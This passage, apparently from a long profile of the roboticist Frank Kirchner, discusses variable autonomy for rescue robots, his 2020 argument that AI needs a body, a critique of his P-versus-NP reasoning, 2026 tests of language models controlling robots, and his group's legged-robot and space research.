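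Kirchner has also sat on the committee on security-relevant research run jointly by the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. The committee advises on the risks of research that others could misuse to cause serious harm, and it supports the ethics commissions that assess individual projects at universities and institutes. It relies mainly on scientists' own sense of responsibility, an approach closer to the one in his written answers.

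In *AI versus Corona*, an undated Plattform Lernende Systeme interview from the coronavirus pandemic, Kirchner said that learning systems could help predict whether contact restrictions would work, but would need detailed data on people's movements. He again separated advice from decisions, saying that whether to collect such data was a political decision and not one for scientists. He also said that robots could already do much more of the cleaning, food distribution and bed moving in hospitals than they did. If he was right, technology was not the only thing delaying what he had forecast in 2017.

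### Who decides when the robot gets stuck

The group's best-developed idea is variable autonomy, in which the share of decisions left to the machine changes with the situation and the machine's competence. *Kompetent im Einsatz* (January 2021), by Beyerer and four co-authors, sets out the idea. Kirchner was not a co-author, but he co-led the group that discussed the text, and Sirko Straube from his Bremen institute managed the project. The paper is therefore evidence of the group's thinking, and only indirectly of Kirchner's.

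Car makers commonly use fixed levels of autonomy, from zero for a car that a person drives to five for one that drives itself. Engineers choose one to three of these levels when they design the system. This works on roads, where rules make most situations predictable. A robot in a disaster area may cross an empty car park and a collapsed building within ten minutes, so Beyerer and his co-authors wanted its autonomy to change during the mission. *Competent in use*, the English summary, gives the aim as "as much autonomy as possible – only as much human intervention as necessary".

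In one of their examples, an operator orders a robot to scout a disaster area for a rescue team. The software checks whether it can match the order to actions and surroundings it has models for, whether the order is permissible and whether the robot has the necessary skills. It then plans the route, and during the mission it keeps comparing the planned state with the actual one.

The robot explores open ground by itself. It is less competent among collapsed buildings, so there the software requests help and proposes a suitable level of autonomy, and the operator chooses one. The operator might approve each step or share control with the robot. If the robot gets stuck and has no useful actions left, the operator steers it remotely. The operator can also step in at any time without being asked.

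Some decisions must never be left to the robot. If a rescue robot finds several injured people and cannot carry them all, its software has to identify this as an ethical choice and report it at once. The incident command then decides whom to rescue first, using criteria fixed in advance. The group had already insisted in 2019 that machines could not replace people as decision-makers in rescue work.

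The robot estimates its own competence from the skills the task needs, the skills it has, the actions still open to it, and current restrictions, including legal and ethical rules. Beyerer and his co-authors give no formula for weighing these factors, but suggest that the software could calculate the expected value of success. Suppose a path through rubble saves ten minutes if the robot gets through and loses sixty if it gets stuck. With a 95% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 minutes, so the robot goes ahead. With a 70% chance, the result is 7 − 18 = −11 minutes, so it requests help.

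But the software has to estimate this chance itself. If the true figure is 70% and the software estimates 95%, the robot drives into the rubble without a request. Such errors are most likely in surroundings unlike those in the software's training data, which is where a rescue robot has to work. The operator's right to intervene gives some protection, but only if the operator is watching.

Variable autonomy is supposed to save attention so that one person can supervise several robots. But Beyerer and his co-authors expect that in disaster relief a person will have to observe the robots constantly for the foreseeable future. Because an operator who has been busy with another robot needs time to understand what is happening before taking over, they call for a component that always keeps the necessary information ready. They don't estimate how many robots one person could supervise safely.

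If the radio link is poor, it can be better to leave control with the robot even when the human is more competent. When a signal takes many minutes to arrive, the right command may come too late.

A robot can also learn from being remotely controlled, because the operator demonstrates the solution in detail. The authors wanted robots to record all mission data and people to decide afterwards which parts to use for training, because operators make mistakes too. In the Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Kirchner worried more generally that machine learning experts are trained in algorithms but seldom in collecting data. He said that a typical scientific paper, by contrast, devotes half its length to explaining how the researchers got their data.

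In January 2021 most of the components for variable autonomy did not exist. Beyerer and his co-authors wrote that no system yet had a built-in way to monitor its own competence, and that automatically recognising ethical dilemmas still needed thorough research. They also called for certification and a legal framework that would tell users what such robots may do. The robots in the 2019 scenarios can diagnose their own faults and request help, so the group's estimate of four to six years was probably too optimistic.

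## The 2020 argument that AI needs a body, and the work since

In 2019 Kirchner became editor in chief of a new journal, *AI Perspectives*. In his opening editorial, he said he had written a position paper for the journal to provoke discussion and replies. The paper, *AI-perspectives: the Turing option*, appeared in 2020 and is the fullest account of his theory of intelligence.

Kirchner begins with Alan Turing's early work on thinking machines and then turns to the AI of his own day, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. He calls such programs functional AI, or "island talents", because they do one thing extremely well and nothing else. AlphaGo could not play chess even at a beginner's level until it had learned the game. Integrative AI combines several AI methods in one machine. A humanoid robot might use one method to recognise a door, another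 to plan a route through it and a third to control its legs.

This distinction has become less clear since 2020. A single language model can now write programs, interpret photographs and operate a robot, and these skills come mostly from training one large network rather than combining specialised programs.

### What Kirchner takes from Turing

The "Turing option" goes back to a 1948 report in which Turing imagined a machine with artificial limbs and senses that would roam the English countryside and learn. Kirchner finds two explicit requirements in it. The machine must learn step by step, perhaps over its whole working life, and store its results so that it needs fewer examples later. It must also move around and handle things in the real world, because simulation is not enough.

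From these he derives further requirements. The machine needs a fairly complex body, since it can hardly explore without legs or handle objects without arms. It also needs some island talents, such as fast and precise perception, as well as a model of its surroundings for reasoning and planning, and control over its own movements.

Kirchner argues that AI needs the physical world because nobody can model it perfectly. A simulation leaves out much of what sand, friction and worn joints do to a robot, so engineers cannot prepare a solution for every case. The robot has to learn to handle problems it cannot solve exactly, as a hiker crosses loose stones without calculating how each will move.

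Turing offers less support for Kirchner's view that a body is indispensable than Kirchner suggests. In the same report, Turing called the roaming machine too slow and impracticable, and proposed working on a "brain" more or less without a body. Kirchner attributes this to the heavy, limited hardware of the 1940s. But in 1950 Turing wrote that legs and eyes need not matter much, and gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood and learned through communication with her teacher.

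### The frog and the generations of robots

Embodiment is the idea that an agent's physical body contributes to its intelligence. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks used it to avoid the usual cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. With a suitable body, a robot could follow a wall using a few dozen lines of code on a tiny processor, though the code worked only on that robot.

Kirchner thinks researchers gave up on the idea too early. Computers improved so quickly that it was easier to write better software for a clumsy body than to design a better one, and he had done this himself with the sewer robot. He wants more "kinematic intelligence", meaning mechanical features that make a task easier. His example is the passive walker, a pair of jointed legs that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer.

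Gerhard Roth, a retired brain researcher at the University of Bremen, kept asking Kirchner an awkward question. How can a frog catch a fly with a seven-gram brain that uses a few watts, when a robot needs kilowatts and millions of pictures just to learn what a fly looks like? (A frog's brain actually weighs well under a gram, so the comparison is even worse for the robot.)

Kirchner answers that the frog doesn't have to learn everything itself, because over many generations frogs evolved a longer tongue, a brain region to control it and a connection from that region to the eyes. He wants engineers to do something similar with robots. One generation would learn a skill in software, which is flexible but needs a lot of computation. Engineers would then build the result into the mechanics or circuits of the next generation, making the body a long-term store of knowledge.

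This could save power and shorten reaction time, which matter on a space probe. But the argument is weaker for robots than for frogs, because an engineer can easily copy a trained network from one robot to another and correct it later by radio. Nobody can replace a leg on Mars, so building knowledge into the body makes sense mainly for skills that are unlikely to change.

The same idea explains his prediction about complexity. He expects that once robots pass a certain threshold of complexity, researchers will develop methods for integrative AI, the robots' intelligence will grow quickly, and their complexity will then fall again. He compares this with the car industry, which first had to learn how to build different models on common platforms and later simplified the drive with electric motors. The prediction is hard to test because he gives no value for the threshold and lists "How complex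 is enough?" among the open questions.

### "Failure is part of the equation"

Kirchner's most important point for engineers is that he expects a shift from machines whose performance they can measure, predict and perhaps verify to machines whose performance they can describe only qualitatively, and where "failure is part of the equation". Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification in every permitted situation, but nobody can list every situation a robot might meet in a collapsed building. If the robot also keeps learning, its software soon differs from the version the engineers checked.

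He knows this sounds unthinkable to an aircraft engineer. When engineers can't model a danger, they usually avoid it. They can't predict the turbulent air around an ice-covered wing, for example, so passengers wait while a ground crew removes the ice. A robot sent into a hostile environment often can't avoid the dangers that engineers can't model.

Engineers can still measure how often such machines fail, so Kirchner's "only qualitatively" goes too far, though he is right that full proof is out of reach. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 AI models, using 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and each model was given each question six times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. It succeeded in 92.4% of cases when it had to answer all four questions in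 a group correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

Small error rates matter even more for a robot that works alone for months. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%. Kirchner's warning is strongest when the ground changes, because a failure rate measured on one kind of ground may underestimate failures on another.

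He also writes that machines must make mistakes to qualify as intelligent. This is less convincing, since a broken thermostat makes mistakes too. Errors result from acting in a world that nobody can fully model, and they don't show that a machine is intelligent.

If failures are unavoidable, someone has to decide how many are acceptable and for which tasks. Kirchner wants to reduce them by building proven knowledge into hardware, but he doesn't suggest a limit. Sirko Straube, deputy director of the RIC, proposed something like a driver's licence for robots in the University of Bremen's *Shaping the Future of Robotics Responsibly* in 2026. A robot would have to prove itself at particular tasks before it was allowed to perform them. Straube also considers errors an integral part of autonomy. He points out that a user can correct a chatbot's nonsense in conversation, but that this doesn't work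 with a robot that is already moving.

### P, NP and strong AI

Kirchner also offers a mathematical argument that integrative AI will not become strong AI, which he associates with machine superiority. The argument uses two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A computer can solve any problem in P in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the answer to a problem in NP is "yes", a computer can check a proposed proof of it within the same kind of limit.

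Kirchner argues that functional AI, which uses one algorithm, stays within P, and that integrative AI, which combines at least two, does too. This holds if the number of algorithms is fixed and each is efficient. For example, if one algorithm takes n² steps and passes n² symbols to another, which takes the cube of its input length, the total is about n² + n⁶ steps, which is still bounded by a fixed power of n. He then says that we must assume strong AI lies in NP, and concludes that integrative AI and strong AI are different.

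But every problem in P is also in NP. If a computer can solve a problem quickly, it can check a proposed proof by ignoring the proof and solving the problem. Placing strong AI in NP therefore does not place it outside P. When Kirchner wrote, nobody had proved that any problem in NP lies outside P.

His conclusion also depends on the premise that strong AI must solve at least one problem outside P. He states this premise but gives no independent reason for it, so he assumes the difference he wants to prove.

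The premise is also doubtful. In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that finding the winner from a given Go position, on boards of any size and under Japanese rules, is a problem outside P. AlphaGo did not solve that problem, yet it plays better than any human on the normal board. People are also intelligent, though they have no known ability to solve such problems efficiently. Kirchner's own distinction between dealing with a problem and solving it weakens his argument. The argument doesn't show that combining algorithms won't produce superintelligence, though he may still be right about that, as he had suggested to parliament on other grounds in 2017.

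### Quantum computers and responsibility

In the last part of the paper, Kirchner asks what would happen if computing power became almost unlimited. He puts his hopes in quantum computers, whose basic unit, the qubit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring it gives either 0 or 1, each with a certain probability. An operation called the Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 into an equal superposition. If a programmer applies it to two qubits that are both 0 and then measures them, the results differ half the time, although both qubits received the same instruction.

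Kirchner sees this as a break with ordinary programming. He compares it to playing a musical instrument, because the programmer controls the qubits with pulses of a chosen frequency, strength and length. He also says that each added qubit doubles the computer's power. More exactly, it doubles how many numbers are needed to describe the machine's state, to about a million billion at 50 qubits. Errors grow as well, since the faintest outside disturbance can destroy a calculation.

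He hopes that quantum computers will one day calculate the airflow around the icy wing, help design drugs and produce training data for neural networks. Calling their resources "nearly unlimited" is still an exaggeration, because reading 50 qubits gives only 50 ordinary bits, and programmers know how to get a very large advantage only for certain kinds of problem. Even the best quantum method needs about √N steps to search N possibilities without any clues, so 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities would take 2⁵⁰ steps, again about a million billion. Kirchner asks what AI can gain from quantum computing, and the bibliography *Frank Kirchner* lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote on quantum reinforcement learning for robot navigation.

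In the editorial, Kirchner had asked whether people were ready for a quantum AI that could "compute next to everything". He ends the position paper by asking what researchers are responsible for if their technology has no limits, but doesn't answer. His one concrete demand is that researchers discuss their work with the public and let those discussions influence what they study. He does not explain who would decide if the public objected.

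### Language models without a childhood

Language models are a difficult case for Kirchner's theory, because they learned mostly from text and images rather than by exploring the world in a body. Kelly and colleagues mention that such models have reached gold-medal level in a programming contest and helped with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If that counts as intelligence, intelligence does not require a body. Kirchner could still defend the narrower claim that a machine can learn to act in the physical world only through physical experience.

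Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to perform the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

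GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It made no mistakes in playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal each time. But in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none of them ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

The failures fit Kirchner's view that contact with real objects is the hard part, but the successes fit it less well, since five practice attempts are far less than the long education he had in mind. The test was also a simulation, which he considers insufficient, so results from real robots matter more. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, 30 times each. The model completed 41.2% of them, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in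 *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in that test before.

Language models now hold the top two places in a robot-control ranking, ahead of systems designed only for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Results also depend heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. In tests published in July 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained beforehand. This arrangement resembles integrative AI but reverses Kirchner's order, since the general intelligence came first, from text and images, and the body came later.

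The strongest support for Kirchner comes from the results on visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in their study to errors in visual perception, especially misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 percentage points for mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3.1 for visual ones. The models had the most trouble with the visual questions, which gave people the least.

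One might expect this from a system that has never picked anything up. But tests with still pictures don't measure physical experience directly, and the researchers had selected questions that at least one model got wrong. The gap is also closing quickly. On the strict measure for vision, the score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in autumn 2026. Experience with a body might make such learning faster, but it no longer looks necessary.

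### What Kirchner's group has built since 2020

In a footnote to the position paper, Kirchner mentions X-Rock, a project paid for by the federal research ministry. His team wanted to develop robot hardware and software together, starting with the individual parts. A new sensor, for example, should come with the software a robot needs to use it.

He announced a publication on this approach, probably *A Development Cycle for Automated Self-Exploration of Robot Behaviors* (2020), which he co-wrote. The paper describes Q-Rock, a development cycle in which software explores what a newly assembled robot can do. The software groups the robot's movements using machine learning and labels them by meaning, so that a reasoning program can use them. This is useful because engineers can't always predict a robot's behaviour from its parts.

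Q-Rock is the closest match to the 2020 programme, since it combines several AI methods and stores what the robot has found out about its own body. But the team illustrated it with a simple reaching movement, which they admit does not justify such a complex procedure. They evaluated the stages only qualitatively, and it is still unclear whether the method saves work on a complicated robot.

Later work continued the joint design of bodies and controllers. A 2025 paper listed in *Frank Kirchner* is about improving a humanoid's chin-ups with evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning. Two earlier papers, from 2022 and 2024, have "increased certifiable stability" in their titles and deal with simpler machines. His group is evidently still pursuing guarantees, although he expects them to become impossible for the most complex robots.

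The largest departure from the position paper came in work done on Vulcano, an Italian island with an active volcano. In 2020 Kirchner had told sceptical students that neural networks might replace much of control theory, just as AlphaGo had surprised the Go champions. In *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration* (2025), Stark, Kumar and colleagues, with Kirchner as last author, instead chose a controller based on physical equations. They argue that purely learned controllers lack explicit safety guarantees and are hard to verify for space missions.

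The team tested the controller on two four-legged robots, a commercial Unitree Go2 and their own B12. One part of the software sets when each foot should touch the ground. Another calculates the forces the feet need to apply, a third plans the path of each swinging leg, and a fourth turns these into joint commands.

The timing comes from animals, as it had with Scorpion. For a robot with its centre of mass at height h and moving at speed v, the length of a stride is

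stride = 2.3 × (v² / gh)^0.3 × h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Dividing the stride by the speed gives the duration of one cycle. Each foot spends a constant 0.2 seconds of the cycle in the air, a rule taken from measurements of Belgian shepherd dogs. With h at 30 cm, a robot walking at half a metre per second takes strides of 33 cm in 0.66 seconds and keeps each foot on the ground for 70% of the time. At one metre per second, the stride grows to 50 cm, the cycle shortens to half a second and the share on the ground falls to 60%.

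The controller also adapts when the robot picks up a load. If the robot stands still and its feet press down with 196 newtons in total, its mass must be 20 kg, and more pressure on the front feet means the load is further forward. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, keeps correcting these estimates. Like Q-learning, the filter adds a share of the latest error to the old value, but engineers have supplied the physics that defines the error.

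In the field test the robot walked more than 700 metres. This supports Kirchner's demand to leave the laboratory and shows that the controller can work on volcanic ground. Judging the robot's reliability would also require knowing how often it fell or needed help. The test is evidence for carefully designed adaptation, not for intelligence that grows out of long experience. *Quadrupeds for Planetary Exploration* (Vyas, Stark and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the tests, presents legged robots as a way to extend the reach of planetary missions, much as the Ingenuity helicopter did on Mars. The project behind the tests also aims for jumps and backflips, according to DFKI's *Expanding the Action-Affordance Envelope for Planetary Exploration using Dynamics Legged Robots*.

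Kirchner co-wrote a 2025 study in *Science Robotics* on how cooperating robots can explore a lava cave and its skylight, a hole in the cave's roof. Such caves interest mission planners because rock protects equipment from radiation and extreme temperatures. The study builds on the robot teamwork his institute had tried in Utah, and it relates more to the call to work in the real world than to the theory of learning over generations.

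VaMEx-ARES, one of the institute's current projects, takes the cooperation further. Kirchner says its aim is navigation and coordination for swarms of different robots that have to work for long periods in Mars-like surroundings. This matches his old interest in long-term autonomy, a robot's ability to work unaided for long periods while keeping and reusing what it has learned.

A 2026 workshop paper by Mariela De Lucas Álvarez, Kirchner and five others is about a learned correction for spacecraft gyroscopes. A gyroscope measures how fast a spacecraft turns, but small errors add up. An error of 0.01 degrees per second amounts to 36 degrees after an hour, so spacecraft also use the stars to determine their orientation. The paper examines which inputs influence the correction for the gyroscope's remaining error and how uncertain that correction is. It combines learning with an established method,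 as Kirchner had recommended in 2020, and addresses his problem of machines that nobody can fully verify, though its subject has little to do with a body that learns by exploring.

As of late 2026, Kirchner is executive director of DFKI in Bremen, a post he has held since 2020. He still heads the RIC and holds the university's chair of robotics. DFKI also lists him as chair of the German space agency's programme committee for robotics and automation, and as a member of the committee on security-relevant research since April 2021.
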